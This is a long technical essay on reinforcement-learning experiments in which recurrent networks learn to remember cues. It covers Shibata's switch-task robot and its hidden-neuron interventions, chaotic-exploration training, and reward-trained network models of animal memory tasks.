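Utsunomiya and Shibata tested the role of the neurons by manipulating them, and in one case the robot acted as if it had forgotten the signal. According to the grant report, the robot had three states in this experiment, heading for the switch or for either of the two goals, and changing the neurons partway through a run changed what it did. In the table, forgetting would mean moving from a lower row back to the top one. A robot that has forgotten the signal should drive to the switch, even if it has just come from there.

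In the other case, the experimenters exchanged the values of hidden neurons partway through a run, and the robot acted as if the two signals had been swapped. It drove to the wrong goal, then went back to the switch and on to the correct goal. Neither the abstract nor the grant report identifies the individual neurons they changed or gives the values they used.

These results are much stronger evidence than a match between a neuron's activity and the cue. When the experimenters change the hidden state, the robot's position, heading and surroundings stay the same, so if it then drives somewhere else, the change must be the cause. A neuron that only reflected the robot's movements could not redirect it. The robot also could not have been relying on its heading alone, because its heading still pointed to the original goal when the hidden state was swapped.

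After the change, the robot competently carried out a different part of the task, which suggests that the experimenters had altered the information it was using and left its ability to drive intact. Random damage to the network might have made it wander or stop instead.

Changing a group of neurons may show that the group can redirect the robot, but not that every neuron in it matters or that the rest of the network holds no copy of the signal. The experimenters could test this by silencing the neurons one at a time, and by making changes of the same size to neurons outside the three groups. Neither test appears in the grant report.

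How long they held the new values in place also matters. If they changed the neurons for a single time step and the robot still drove all the way to the other goal, the network must have kept the new information by itself. If they held the values fixed throughout, the neurons might only pass on a decision stored elsewhere. The report describes changing the values partway through but gives neither the duration nor a count of how often the manipulations worked.

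Even a perfect intervention on the trained network would not show how much of the memory came from reward and how much from the starting weights. The experimenters could separate the two by making the same changes before, during and after training. The experiment's best evidence of learning is for the connection between the signal and the goal, because the starting weights could not have contained information about which goal a signal stood for.

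The success of these interventions is slightly at odds with Shibata's 2017 claim that a function which emerges through learning has no clear location in the network, and that its name is just a label people use to understand it. In the switch task, the experimenters found groups of neurons with recognisable roles and used them to control the robot. The claim and the finding can both be true if these groups are only the most visible part of a process spread more widely through the network. Still, a network trained without designed modules had developed something enough like a memory module for people to find it and change its contents.

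### More than one switch

The same network approach failed when the robot had to visit several switches before going to a goal. Shibata left the problem of learning to move through three or more states in sequence for future work. Another recurrent network later learned a two-switch task from rewards and punishments.

Visiting several switches is harder than visiting one because the network has to hold its state steady between switches and still change it at the right moment. With one switch, it normally needs to make such a change only once per run. Strong positive feedback keeps the state steady but also makes it harder to change. In the one-neuron example, an input has to push the activity past zero to change what the neuron stores, and a stronger self-connection makes the memory more resistant to both noise and new signals.

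In *ニューラルネットを用いた強化学習で，どこまで高次機能の創発が説明できるかへの挑戦*, a self-assessment written a year before the final report, Shibata (2010) wrote that recurrent networks were hard to train and that training and debugging took a long time. The project had fallen somewhat behind, mainly because of the broken robot. Shibata had hoped the project would lead towards symbols and logical thought, but according to the final report, it produced no major results on symbol processing. In 2017, Shibata still had not seen "thinking" that required a series of changes from one state to another.

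In *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors*, Shibata (2025) drops backpropagation through time and instead trains how a recurrent network's activity develops. The method keeps the network chaotic, meaning that small differences in its state can grow into large ones, so the network can explore through its own activity. It also uses the temporal-difference error to make that activity either more repeatable or more varied. The method worked on two tasks that involve change over time, and Shibata suggests that it could become a basis for the emergence of thinking.

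## Going back when the expected reward does not come

After Utsunomiya and Shibata swapped the robot's memory, it drove to the wrong goal, then went back to the switch and from there to the correct goal. Shibata briefly described this kind of behaviour in 2017, writing that after unexpected results the agent "went back to check the state in the previous stage without any direction".

The previous stage is the part of the task where the robot picks up the signal. "Without any direction" presumably means that nobody had programmed the return or prompted the robot to make it. The word "check" is an interpretation, because the experimenters could see only a robot driving from a goal to a switch. Shibata doesn't give the number of trials or explain the mechanism, and the abstract of *Contextual Behaviors and Internal Representations Acquired by Reinforcement Learning* mentions the swapped memory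 but not the return.

The swap had left the wrong goal in the network's hidden state, and the second visit to the switch replaced it with the right one. A network that could store a signal only once per run would have driven to the same wrong goal again. This network could therefore overwrite its memory as well as hold it, although a successful run in training needed only one visit to the switch.

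### Two switches before the goal

The 2008 approach had failed when the robot had to visit several switches. In *Emergence of Multi-step Discrete State Transition through Reinforcement Learning*, Samsudin, Sawatsubashi and Shibata (2012) trained a recurrent network to perform a task with two switches, using only rewards and punishments. The robot again moved through a continuous space. In 2025, Shibata still called it "very difficult" to train a recurrent network from scratch to go through several states in sequence.

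After training, two types of hidden node represented the changes of state. The abstract does not specify what each type responded to, but two on/off types are enough to keep track of three stages. One possible scheme is this:

| Stage | First type | Second type |
|---|---|---|
| On the way to the first switch | off | off |
| Between the switches | on | off |
| On the way to the goal | on | on |

Samsudin and colleagues also report that the robot repeated an "interesting behavior" when it got no reward at the goal. This most likely means that it went round the switches again, returned to the goal, and kept doing this while the goal still gave no reward.

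The repeated trips are some evidence that the robot is rerunning its routine rather than checking its memory. If it went back because it might have misremembered something, one trip would be enough to check, and a second would add little if the switches gave the same signals as before. A robot that simply reruns its routine has no such reason to stop. The evidence isn't conclusive, because trying again would also make sense if the goal gave a reward only some of the time.

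### What could have happened in training

Early in training, when its movements are close to random, a robot must sometimes reach a goal and get no reward because it hasn't visited the switch, or because it visited the switch and then chose the wrong goal. It would have had plenty of experience of both, but not of doing everything right and still getting no reward.

No published description of either experiment establishes whether correct arrivals ever went unrewarded in training, but they probably did not. The description of the 2008 task mentions no exceptions to the rule that the robot got its reward if it went to the goal that the signal indicated. Samsudin and colleagues mention the missing reward only when they describe the repeated behaviour, which suggests that they were testing a trained network.

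Whether a run continued after a mistaken arrival matters just as much. If every arrival ended the run, the network never practised driving away from a goal, so reward cannot have taught it to go back. If the run continued, the robot could still go to the switch and earn its reward, so training would have strengthened that response. In that case, the robot learned to drive from a goal to a switch after its own mistakes, and then did the same when it had not made a mistake.

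*Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Doya and Tani, 2019) gives clearer evidence, using a task based on the one from 2008. A two-wheeled robot has to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order, starting from random positions. Each target gives a reward once, and only in the correct sequence. An episode ends when the robot has finished or has taken 128 steps. A robot that reaches green before red gets no reward and has to go elsewhere, so it learns to recover from unrewarded arrivals as part of the task. After training, the robot completed more than 95% of episodes on average over 20 repeats.

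### How a network can react to a reward that isn't there

During training, the learning algorithm computes a temporal-difference error at every step. Suppose the critic predicts 0.95 as the robot reaches the goal, no reward comes, and the critic's next prediction is 0.65. With a discount of 0.99, the error is δ = 0 + 0.99 × 0.65 − 0.95 ≈ −0.31. It is negative because the outcome was worse than predicted. The algorithm uses this error to adjust the weights but does not give it to the network as an input. If reward is not an input either, the network has no direct information that the expected reward did not come.

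The simplest indirect sign of a missing reward is that the run continues. If every correct arrival in training ended the run, the network never received an input from the step after a correct arrival. When the experimenters withhold the reward and let the robot carry on, the network receives that input for the first time and could respond by turning back.

If learning is still on, the negative error also changes the weights. These changes are usually tiny, as they were for the one-unit network in the corridor. A few of them are unlikely to make a robot turn round at once, but they could gradually weaken its preference for the goal if the reward is missing many times. Shibata hopes to make greater use of this effect with the 2025 method, so that an agent starts exploring again when expected rewards stop coming.

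Designers can also give the network the current reward as an input. Like many later agents, the robot of Han and colleagues senses this reward along with the distances and angles to the targets, so its network can immediately distinguish a rewarded arrival from an unrewarded one.

Without that input, and with fixed weights, the robot's return can't be a response to the missing reward itself. If the experimenters gave the reward in one run and withheld it in another, but let both runs continue, the network would calculate the same output in both whenever the robot's position, sensor readings and hidden state were the same. Any difference in where the robot went would have to come from random exploration. The robot goes back because it has arrived and the run hasn't ended. After a reward, it normally doesn't go back, but only because the reward ends the run.

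### When checking pays

The most generous explanation is that the robot learned that checking is worthwhile. After finding one goal empty, the robot could return to the switch, pick up the signal and go where it indicates, or it could drive straight to the other goal. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how these two options compare.

Let *r* be the reward at the correct goal, *d* the penalty for another wrong arrival, and *p* the probability that the other goal pays. Let *c* be the cost of the extra travel if the robot goes by way of the switch. Assume also that the switch always gives the right signal and that a second mistake ends the run. The expected results are then

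- straight to the other goal: *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*;
- back to the switch first: *r* − *c*.

Returning is better when *r* − *c* is greater than *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, which simplifies to

(1 − *p*)(*r* + *d*) > *c*.

The left-hand side is the chance that the other goal is wrong, multiplied by the sum of the reward the robot would miss and the penalty it would receive. The right-hand side is the reward it loses by travelling back to check. For example, with the illustrative values (not taken from the experiments) *p* = 0.6, *r* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, well above 0.2, so the robot should go back. With a discount of 0.99, a detour of 22 steps reduces a reward of 1 by about 0.2.

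With the other numbers unchanged, the choice depends on *p* as follows:

| Probability that the other goal pays | Straight to the other goal | Back to the switch first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The two options break even at *p* ≈ 0.87. If the robot can still go back after a second mistake, guessing becomes less risky. For example, if a late return adds a travel penalty of 0.3, the total penalty for a wrong guess is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 instead of 1.5, and the break-even point falls to *p* = 0.75.

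The last row of the table does not fit this explanation well. In the 2008 task, only one of the two goals gives a reward. A robot that has visited the switch and then found one goal empty has enough information to tell that the reward is at the other, so *p* is 1 and going back to the switch wastes time. Utsunomiya and Shibata's robot went back anyway, whereas Bakker's office agent went almost straight from the wrong room to the right one.

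Checking would still make sense if the robot could not be sure it had visited the switch. It might have passed close by without touching it, and then neither goal would give a reward until it went back. If 40% of the unrewarded arrivals in training had happened this way and the rest because the robot chose the wrong goal, *p* would be 0.6, as in the illustration. But the trained network had a group of neurons that represented having driven over the switch, and it could have used them to tell the two cases apart.

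A robot could follow the inequality perfectly without representing doubt. Training by reward favours the actions that bring the most reward on average, however the network arrives at them. If returning is the better choice in most situations that come up in training, a fixed habit of driving to the switch after any unrewarded arrival earns nearly as much reward as a careful estimate of *p*. The designer can calculate the terms of the inequality even if none of them appear in the network.

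Evidence of something like doubt would have to come from how the behaviour varies. A network that tracks how reliable its memory is should return more often after a brief or noisy signal than after a clear one, even with identical sensor readings at the goal. It should also return less often when the detour is long. The positions of the switch and goals changed from run to run in the 2008 task, so the experimenters could have looked for the effect of distance without training another network.

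### A routine that starts again

Samsudin and colleagues attribute the repetition to the interaction between the network and the environment, based on the discrete state changes the network had learned. They do not explain it in terms of checking or doubt.

Using the on/off scheme from the table above, such an interaction could work like this:

1. With both types of node off, the network steers the robot towards the first switch.
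2. The sensor readings at the first switch turn on the first type, and the robot heads for the second switch.
3. The readings at the second switch turn on the second type, and the robot heads for the goal.
4. If the run continues at the goal, the readings there turn both types off, and the robot heads for the first switch again.

The hidden state determines where the robot goes, which in turn determines what changes the hidden state next. No step in this loop requires the network to predict a reward or detect that one is missing.

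The idea that reaching the goal resets the memory is more specific than the published explanation, which would also allow the hidden state at the goal to differ from the one at the start, as long as it sends the robot in the same direction. But a reset would explain why the robot goes to the switch instead of the other goal, and why it repeats the whole trip for as long as the run continues. It would also help explain how the 2008 robot replaced its swapped memory. If reaching the goal had already cleared the old signal, the second visit to the switch was no different from a first visit.

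Step 4 is the weak point. If every run had ended at the goal, reward could not have trained the network to clear its memory there, because nothing that happened afterwards affected the score. The reset would have to be a side effect of weights trained for other purposes. But if runs continued after mistakes, a reset would have been useful. A robot that arrives at the goal with its nodes wrongly on, perhaps because it only brushed past a switch, does better if they turn off when the run doesn't end.

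Another experiment from Shibata's group shows that a learned routine can repeat far beyond its training. *Exploration of a Breakthrough Technology for Emergence of Symbol Processing* (Shibata, 2014) describes a simulated robot in a series of rooms, each with a switch in the middle that opens one of four doors. The robot's eleven inputs give its distance from the walls in eight directions and the position of the switch. The group trained it in stages, rewarding it first for reaching the second room, then the third, and finally the fourth.

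Some hidden neurons in the trained network responded differently before and after a door opened, whichever door it was. Others changed abruptly when the robot entered a new room. In a longer series of rooms, the same robot passed through more than 20 to reach the goal, with no further training.

Shibata presents this as evidence that the network's representation of its situation generalises. This also makes a restart at the goal more plausible. But each new room prompted the robot with an unpressed switch and closed doors, and training had already rewarded it for restarting the routine in the second and third rooms. If nothing visible changed when the robot reached the goal in the switch tasks, it had to restart without such a prompt.

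### An accident of generalisation

A trained network produces some movement for any combination of inputs and hidden state, including combinations that never occurred in training. If training runs always ended at the goal, training never included the moments after an unrewarded arrival, so the robot's next movements depended on weights adjusted for other situations.

Training had given the 2008 robot only three places to go: the switch, goal 1 and goal 2. If it left the goal it had just reached and followed any route it had learned, it could only head for the switch or the other goal. Even if an accident of the network's weights decided which, the robot would go back to the switch in a fair proportion of runs, and an observer could easily take this for a sensible decision.

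Knowing how many networks go back would help to show whether the behaviour is an accident. If it is, it should depend on the random starting weights, so that some networks return while others push against the goal, drive in circles or try the other goal. If nearly every successful network returns, something about the task or the training method must be responsible. Shibata's 2017 account refers to "an agent", so it is unclear whether the group saw the behaviour in one network or in many.

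The behaviour could be both an accident of training and a restart of the network's memory, because the first explanation concerns how it arose and the second how it works. Training may have left the network with a tendency to reset its memory at the goal even though no reward depended on it, or the network could equally have learned to reset because going back had earned reward in training. A restart fits the published evidence best, given the repeated trips, the longer route via the switch and the authors' own explanation. It is still unknown whether reward taught the network to restart.

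### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest way to test how reward affects the return is to vary the training. One set of networks could learn the switch task with runs that end at every arrival, and another with runs that continue after a mistake, so that going back can still earn the reward. In a third set, the runs would continue but the switch would stop working after the first visit. All three sets would then take the same test, in which a correct arrival earns nothing. If the robot goes back because checking earned rewards in training, only the second set should do so reliably. Returns in the first set would have to be a by-product of other learning, and training twenty or more networks per set would show how consistently they occur.

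A reset should also be visible in the hidden state. The experimenters could record the state at the start of a run, just before arrival and just after, and see whether it jumps back towards its starting value. *μVLA* (2026) reports a similar measurement of recurrent memory in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. In one task, something displaces an object and the robot has to put it back in its original place. The memory changed sharply at the first step and again at about step 18, when the robot switched to returning the object. In the switch task, a jump would have to be back towards the starting value to indicate a reset, because a network that had decided to check would also change its state.

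The experimenters could also start a fresh run with the robot at the goal and the hidden state at its usual starting value. If arrival causes a full reset, the robot should follow almost the same path in this run as it does after an unrewarded arrival. The comparison only works if the robot can't tell from its surroundings which situation it is in. *RoboRAM* (2026) includes a real-robot task designed this way. The robot's button presses leave no visible trace, and the finished scene looks the same as one of the possible starting scenes, so the robot needs memory to tell a completed task from a new one.

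Changing the hidden state would be a stronger test than recording it. Han and colleagues held the activity of their network's slower, higher-level neurons at fixed values, which made the robot keep pursuing the wrong target. In the switch task, the experimenters could hold the memory neurons at the values they have just before the robot reaches the goal. If a reset causes the return, the robot should then stay at the goal or keep steering towards it. They could also write the starting values into the hidden state while the robot is still on its way to the goal. *μVLA* includes two interventions that could be adapted, one that locks the memory to its first-step value and one that replaces it with random noise before every step. If the starting values send the robot back to the switch but equally large random changes do not, the early state is enough to produce the return.

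The task with two switches also makes it possible to tell whether the robot is returning to check or starting again. With one switch, these look the same because the previous stage is also the first. With two switches in a fixed order, a full reset should always send the robot to the first one. The experimenters could make the signal at the second switch faint, leave the first one clear, and then withhold the reward. A robot that returns to check the faint signal should head for the second switch.

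## Camera images, hidden goals and changing tasks in Shibata's later experiments

The 2008 robot picked up its signal by driving over a switch. In the group's next memory experiment, the network had to find the signal in a camera image before remembering it. Later experiments hid the goal or changed the task once the agent had learned it.

### An arrow seen through a camera

Shibata had planned to put pictures of arrows in the maze of rooms to show the robot the way. Instead, the group used a movable camera in front of a monitor. Shibata (2011) describes the set-up in *A challenge towards how far the emergence of higher functions*, the final report on the grant that also funded the switch task. The monitor shows an arrow picked at random from several patterns, and a recurrent network receives the camera image and moves the camera. The network gets a reward if the camera follows the arrow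 and a target comes into view, and a punishment if the camera goes the wrong way. For part of the movement, neither the arrow nor the target is in view, so the network has to remember which way to go.

Utsunomiya and Shibata published the experiment in 2011. After training, they found hidden neurons that represented the arrow's direction regardless of its shape, even though the researchers had not specified which of the two mattered. These neurons kept the information when the arrow was out of view.

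The rewards make this grouping useful because the correct camera movement depends on an arrow's direction, not its shape. The network loses nothing by treating two left-pointing arrows of different shapes alike, but it is punished if it confuses two arrows of the same shape that point in different directions. In the report on a later grant, Shibata builds on the idea that concepts form according to differences in what an agent should do.

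The same reasoning explains why the network may fail on a new arrow. It trained on only four patterns, and it could earn every reward by learning the meaning of each one separately, without finding a feature that all arrows share. In the annual report for 2009, Shibata lists poor generalisation to other arrows as a problem, along with slow learning and some runs that did not learn at all, "although the learning is simple". *Challenge toward seeing how far the emergence of higher functions*, the self-assessment of May 2010, still reports no confirmed generalisation to new arrows. The final report, a year later, records limited generalisation to an arrow outside the training set. The group tried adding edge information to the camera image, but ran out of time and could show an improvement only in a simulation with labelled answers.

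Processing the images was probably not the main difficulty in the arrow task. Under the same grant, a four-legged robot learned to find another robot and touch noses with it in 80 to 90% of attempts, using 6,000 image signals under varying light and backgrounds. That robot could see its goal as it approached, so it didn't need memory. In the arrow task, the reward comes after the arrow has disappeared, so the learning signal has to pass back through the steps without an arrow and then through the layers that process the image. Learning to read the arrow and learning to store it therefore depend on each other, as do learning to store the cue and learning to use it in the corridor task.

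The evidence that the camera network used these neurons is weaker than the evidence for the 2008 robot. Shibata's accounts of the arrow task describe only what the neurons represented, and nobody reports having changed them to see what happened. If only the camera image reached the network, it must have relied on its hidden state while the view was empty, but that doesn't show how much these neurons contributed. Shibata's 2017 survey also describes a 2014 experiment that combines camera movement with word recognition in the same way.

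### Searching for a goal that cannot be seen

An agent usually explores at random in order to learn, but Shibata wanted an agent to learn how to explore. Goto and Shibata (2010), in *Acquisition of deterministic exploration and purposive memory through reinforcement learning*, used a three-by-three grid with an invisible goal. According to the final grant report, the walls and the goal were in new random positions each time. The network learned the values of its actions by Q-learning.

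If the agent enters a cell and the search continues without a reward, the goal isn't there, and the agent should look elsewhere. It needs memory to know which cells it has ruled out. If the goal is equally likely to be in any of the eight cells other than the starting one, the first new cell has a 1 in 8 chance of containing it. After four empty cells, the next new cell has a 1 in 4 chance, and after seven, the goal must be in the last one. The value of entering a new cell should therefore rise during the search, even if the agent's surroundings look the same.

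The trained network's values took past experience into account, and its search was close to optimal. Shibata reports that it predicted how likely the goal was to appear as it searched. Its learning also partly carried over to some new mazes. A nine-cell maze is very small, but the agent could not succeed by memorising one route through it.

### A memory that improves predictions but not actions

In a related task, Goto and Shibata placed a branch at a random position along the agent's path. The network remembered where the branch was, and its estimate of future reward at a dead end depended on that position. But the agent did not need this memory to follow the best path, as Shibata and Goto (2012) point out in *Emergence of Exploration Behavior and Multi-valued Memory through Reinforcement Learning*.

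An invented layout shows how this can happen. An agent walks to the end of a corridor, finds nothing, and has to go back to a side branch, where the goal is one cell inside. The branch is two, five or eight cells back, with equal probability. The reward is 1 and the discount is 0.9, so a reward that arrives on the third step is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Pushing against the wall wastes one step, which multiplies the value by 0.9 again.

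| Cells back to the branch | Steps to the goal | Value of turning back | Value of pushing against the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Turning back is the best action in every row, and the agent will see the branch again when it gets there. A network that has forgotten the branch can at best predict the average values, 0.61 for turning back and 0.55 for pushing. The agent still turns back because that value is higher, but the network's prediction is wrong by as much as 0.20. Q-learning trains the network to reduce such errors whether or not they affect what the agent does, so training favors remembering the branch.

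More accurate predictions can sometimes improve behaviour indirectly. An agent passing the branch on its way out might have to choose between looking inside and walking on. The value of walking on reflects the extra steps needed to come back later, and Q-learning estimates it from the values of later steps. If the network gave every dead end the same value, the agent could make the wrong choice at the branch. In Goto and Shibata's task, however, the best path did not depend on this.

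This kind of memory complicates the search for memory in a trained network, because a neuron may reliably store past information without affecting any action. If experimenters swapped the remembered branch position at the dead end, the predicted reward should change, but the agent would turn back as before. A network may therefore have memory even if an intervention doesn't change its behaviour. In an actor-critic with two separate networks, storing the branch position would help only the critic.

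The branch position can take more than two values, which makes it harder to store than a left or right cue. The network stored it by passing a value from one hidden neuron to another. Positive feedback has two stable states, so it would lose the differences between intermediate values.

The group found the same mechanism in a task where the agent had to catch a moving object that could vanish on the way. The object's speed and direction varied, and so did the right moment to catch it. One neuron's activity depended on how long the object took to cross the area just before the place where it might vanish. This shifted when another neuron became active, and several neurons relayed the delay until it was time for the catch, so the agent caught slow objects later. Such a relay suits information that the agent needs for a limited time.

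### Exploration without random noise

As of 2017, Shibata had not yet seen "thinking" emerge. The robot with two switches had learned a series of state changes, but reaching a switch could trigger the next change, whereas a person can think with closed eyes and covered ears. In the 2025 paper, Shibata describes state changes without an outside trigger as particularly hard to train.

As a way forward, Shibata proposes that "exploration grows into thinking through learning". The group's earlier networks began with weights that held their state steady, so training had to create every change of state. A chaotic network already moves from state to state by itself, so training only has to make those movements more useful.

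Chaos also replaces the random numbers that agents normally use to explore. If the gap between two almost identical states grows by a factor of e^0.1 per step, it is about 22,000 times larger after 100 steps. A difference of one millionth becomes about 0.02, and the agent can soon end up somewhere quite different. Unlike added noise, this variation depends on the network's state and weights, so training can change where and how much the agent explores.

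Matsuki and Shibata (2016), in *Reward-Based Learning of a Memory-Required Task Based on the Internal Dynamics*, tested the idea on a memory task that Hoerzer and colleagues had used to train a chaotic network with rewards and added noise. Matsuki and Shibata removed the noise. The network still learned the task, and the amount of exploration adjusted itself during training. A learning rule that the group had designed for chaotic networks also worked, but with problems. Hoerzer's approach builds on reservoir computing, which usually relies on a large recurrent network whose activity already reflects recent inputs. Success with such a network is therefore stronger evidence that chaos can replace noise than that reward taught the network to hold information.

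The following year, Shibata and Yuki Goto (not the Kenta Goto who worked on the mazes) used a chaotic network to teach a two-wheeled robot with a simple visual sensor to avoid obstacles. Training the connections between hidden neurons was a weak point in these early attempts, and Shibata recalls that in a 2015 method it did not improve performance at all.

### How the 2025 method trains a chaotic network

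The method in *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* adjusts how strongly each neuron reacts to small differences in its inputs. Shibata calls this the neuron's sensitivity. For a neuron with output *o* and a tanh squashing function, it is

*s* = (1 − *o*²) · ‖*w*‖,

where ‖*w*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared input weights. Take a neuron for which ‖*w*‖ = 1.5. When its output is 0, its sensitivity is 1.5, so a small difference between two inputs can grow by half as it passes through. When its output is 0.8, the sensitivity is only 0.54, and the difference shrinks by almost half or more.

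Two rules change the weights. If a neuron's average sensitivity falls below a target, sensitivity adjustment raises it, which keeps the network from settling down completely. Otherwise the temporal-difference error δ decides:

change in *w* = −η · δ · (gradient of *s* with respect to *w*),

where η is the learning rate. When δ is positive, the sensitivity falls. Similar states then lead to more similar results, so the agent is more likely to repeat what it did. When δ is negative, the sensitivity rises and the agent's behaviour becomes more varied.

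To learn, each neuron in the actor needs only δ and its own inputs, weights and output. The actor therefore learns without backpropagation through time, and in the first test, training it took about an eighth as much computation. The critic, a separate recurrent network, still used backpropagation over 20 steps. Each neuron in the actor's upper hidden layer also keeps 80% of its internal activity from one step to the next, which helps the actor remember.

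### A subgoal and then a final goal

In the first test, an agent in a square field 20 units wide has to enter one circle, the subgoal, and then another, the final goal. It gets a reward of 0.8 for doing both in that order, and a penalty of 0.03 for every step it spends in the final goal too early. An overhead sensor with 121 cells shows only the agent. One more input is on only while the agent is inside the subgoal, so after leaving, the agent has to remember that it has been there.

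The agent has less to remember here than in the switch task of 2008. The circles never move, and the agent doesn't have to choose between two goals. At top speed, it can cross the gap between the circles in only about three steps.

An agent could solve the task without memory, much as an agent in a wide corridor can use its position to store a cue. It could always approach the subgoal from the sides or from above, and always move down the strip between the circles. If it started in that strip, it would pass through the final goal too early, receive a small penalty and go round to the subgoal. From the 46 starting points in Shibata's test, this route would take about 13 steps on average, and the limit for a successful run was 20. The success rates therefore can't show that the agents remembered the subgoal. A better test would be to wipe the actor's hidden state just after the agent leaves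 the subgoal circle and see whether the agent turns back.

After 20,000 episodes, Shibata swapped the actor's two outputs, so that the one for sideways movement controlled vertical movement and vice versa. An agent trying to go up and left would go down and right. Training then continued for another 20,000 episodes. Shibata compared six ways of training the actor, with 40 runs of each. A run succeeded if learning did not stall and the agent averaged no more than 20 steps in tests before and after the swap.

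| Training of the actor | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full new method | 36 of 40 |
| New method, with δ not used to train connections within the hidden layers | Worse than the full method |
| New method without sensitivity adjustment | Worse than the full method |
| Backpropagation through time with added noise | About 40% |
| The same, plus sensitivity adjustment | 36 of 40 |
| Sensitivity adjustment, with errors not carried back in time | Worse than with errors carried back |

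The new method and the best conventional one succeeded equally often. Most of the gap between 40% and 90% came from sensitivity adjustment, which works with either kind of learning. Of the new method's four unsuccessful runs, two stalled before the swap, and two seemed to learn well but were then too slow in a test. In the second row, training the connections between hidden neurons with δ clearly helped, which answers the earlier doubt about them.

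The new method's advantage appeared after the swap, when it recovered much faster. In one pair of runs, the conventional agent finished eight of the first ten episodes stuck in a corner area, and the new agent finished none there. Being stuck produced frequent negative errors, which raised the neurons' sensitivity and made the agent explore again. With learning switched off, the new agent also went to a corner and stayed there, so it could not recover through its hidden state alone and had to change its weights. The swap left the order of the goals unchanged, so the agent had to relearn how to steer, and the result is little evidence of how quickly it could learn to remember something new.

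The second test depends more on the hidden state. The agent pushes a slider back and forth to turn a wheel, and its actor receives only four brief signals as the wheel passes certain angles, which are the same in both directions. Between signals the actor's input is blank, so a network without memory would have to apply the same force whenever the input was blank. The full method had the highest success rate and reached about 30 turns per episode. After 5,000 episodes Shibata reversed the rewarded direction, and within 200 more the wheel was turning the new way on average.

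Learning was less stable with the new method, and the network's outputs often reached their limits, which made the agent move diagonally. The agent also took more steps in the final test than the best conventional agent, because exploration is part of how the network chooses its movements and can't be switched off. Shibata adds that the method has many settings, and that a single desktop computer was not enough to tune them systematically.

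Neither test required the kind of thinking that Shibata had found missing in 2017. The goal changes only once in the navigation task, fewer times than in the task with two switches, and a sensor signal marks the change. Turning the wheel requires continuing internal activity, but the sensors keep supplying signals. Shibata acknowledges that the paper could not clearly show the method's advantages for thinking. The paper does provide a way to train a network that keeps changing state by itself, and evidence that such a network can explore again when its rewards fall.

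Shibata nevertheless ends the paper by asking researchers to stop developing the method, at least until people reach a consensus on it, because machines that think and make discoveries by themselves could threaten humanity. For the same reason, Shibata left out of the paper some ideas for overcoming some of the remaining problems.

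## Reward-trained networks on the memory tasks given to laboratory animals

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks for a different reason from Shibata's. They want a model of a brain circuit in which they can record every unit and change any connection, which nobody can do in a living brain. They usually train a network on a task that monkeys or mice have learned, then compare its activity with recordings from the animals.

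Most early models of this kind learned from the correct output, which an animal never gets. A monkey makes a choice, receives juice or no juice, and has to infer from that which choice was correct. Song, Yang and Wang therefore trained their networks by reward as well, in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (2017).

### A vibration remembered for three seconds

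One task comes from a 1999 experiment in which monkeys felt two vibrations, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The network receives the first frequency as a constant input for half a second and, after a delay of about three seconds, receives the second. It then chooses one of two answers. The reward is 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong one, and −1 for breaking off early.

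Remembering a left or right cue takes only two stable states, but here the network has to remember a point on a scale. Success is harder to interpret than in the corridor. Suppose the frequencies are 10, 18, 26 and 34 Hz and the two vibrations always differ by 8 Hz, which gives six equally likely pairs. An agent that ignores the first vibration can always be right when the second is 10 or 34 Hz, and right half the time otherwise. That averages four correct answers in six, so a network would have to beat 67% to show that it remembers anything.

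Song and colleagues report that the network learned the task. Its units differed greatly from one another in how they responded to the first frequency, much like neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The units were a variant of the GRU, so their gates already helped them hold information.

### A value network needed only for learning

The system is an actor-critic made of two recurrent networks, both trained by backpropagation through time. The decision network receives the inputs and chooses the actions. The value network receives the decision network's activity and chosen actions, and predicts future reward.

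The prediction makes individual weight updates vary much less without changing their average effect. If the network already succeeds on 95% of easy trials, then without a prediction, every success would count for 1 and strengthen all the choices on that trial, including accidental ones. With the prediction, a success counts for 0.05 and a failure for −0.95.

Song and colleagues found that the decision network could sometimes learn without the value network, but much less reliably. Once trained, it works without the value network. They compare these results with experiments in which animals need the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, to learn or adapt but not to perform a learned skill. The model suggests a reason for this pattern, but its designers built in the result about performance by giving the decision network no input from the value network.

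The value network's errors change only its own weights, so the decision network had to learn what to store from the rewards for its choices. When the two networks share a hidden layer, the value network's errors can also help train the decision network's memory.

Another of their tasks tests whether a network can act on its own uncertainty, which the 2008 robot's return to the switch did not settle. The network receives noisy evidence for left or right and then waits 1.2 to 1.8 seconds. On a random half of trials, a third option with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 appears during the wait. A correct left or right choice earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, so the network should take the guaranteed reward when its chance of being right is below 70%.

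The trained network took the sure option more often after weak or brief evidence. When it was offered the sure option and declined it, it was right more often than on trials without the offer. Song and colleagues conclude, as earlier researchers had for monkeys, that the choice depended on how the evidence had turned out on that particular trial as well as on the trial's difficulty. The hidden state must therefore have carried information about that evidence. The network learned to use this information from reward alone, without being given a correct level of confidence.

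### One reward at the end of each trial

The brain is unlikely to learn by backpropagation through time, which runs backwards through stored activity and uses information that a single connection does not have. *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics observed during cognitive tasks* (Miconi, 2017) replaces backpropagation with a rule that uses only the information available at each connection, plus one reward at the end of the trial.

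The network receives two brief stimuli, each either A or B, and has to report whether they differ. The second stimulus alone gives no clue to the answer, so an agent without memory would be right only half the time. The pause between the stimuli lasts 200 milliseconds. Each neuron's activity decays with a time constant of 30 milliseconds, so without input from other neurons, only about 0.1% of it would remain after the pause. The memory therefore has to come from the connections between neurons.

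The learning rule works in three steps:

1. Each neuron receives a small random push about three times a second.
2. Each connection multiplies its input by the receiving neuron's deviation from its recent average, cubes the result, and adds it to a running total.
3. At the end of the trial, the connection changes in proportion to this total times the difference between the actual and expected reward.

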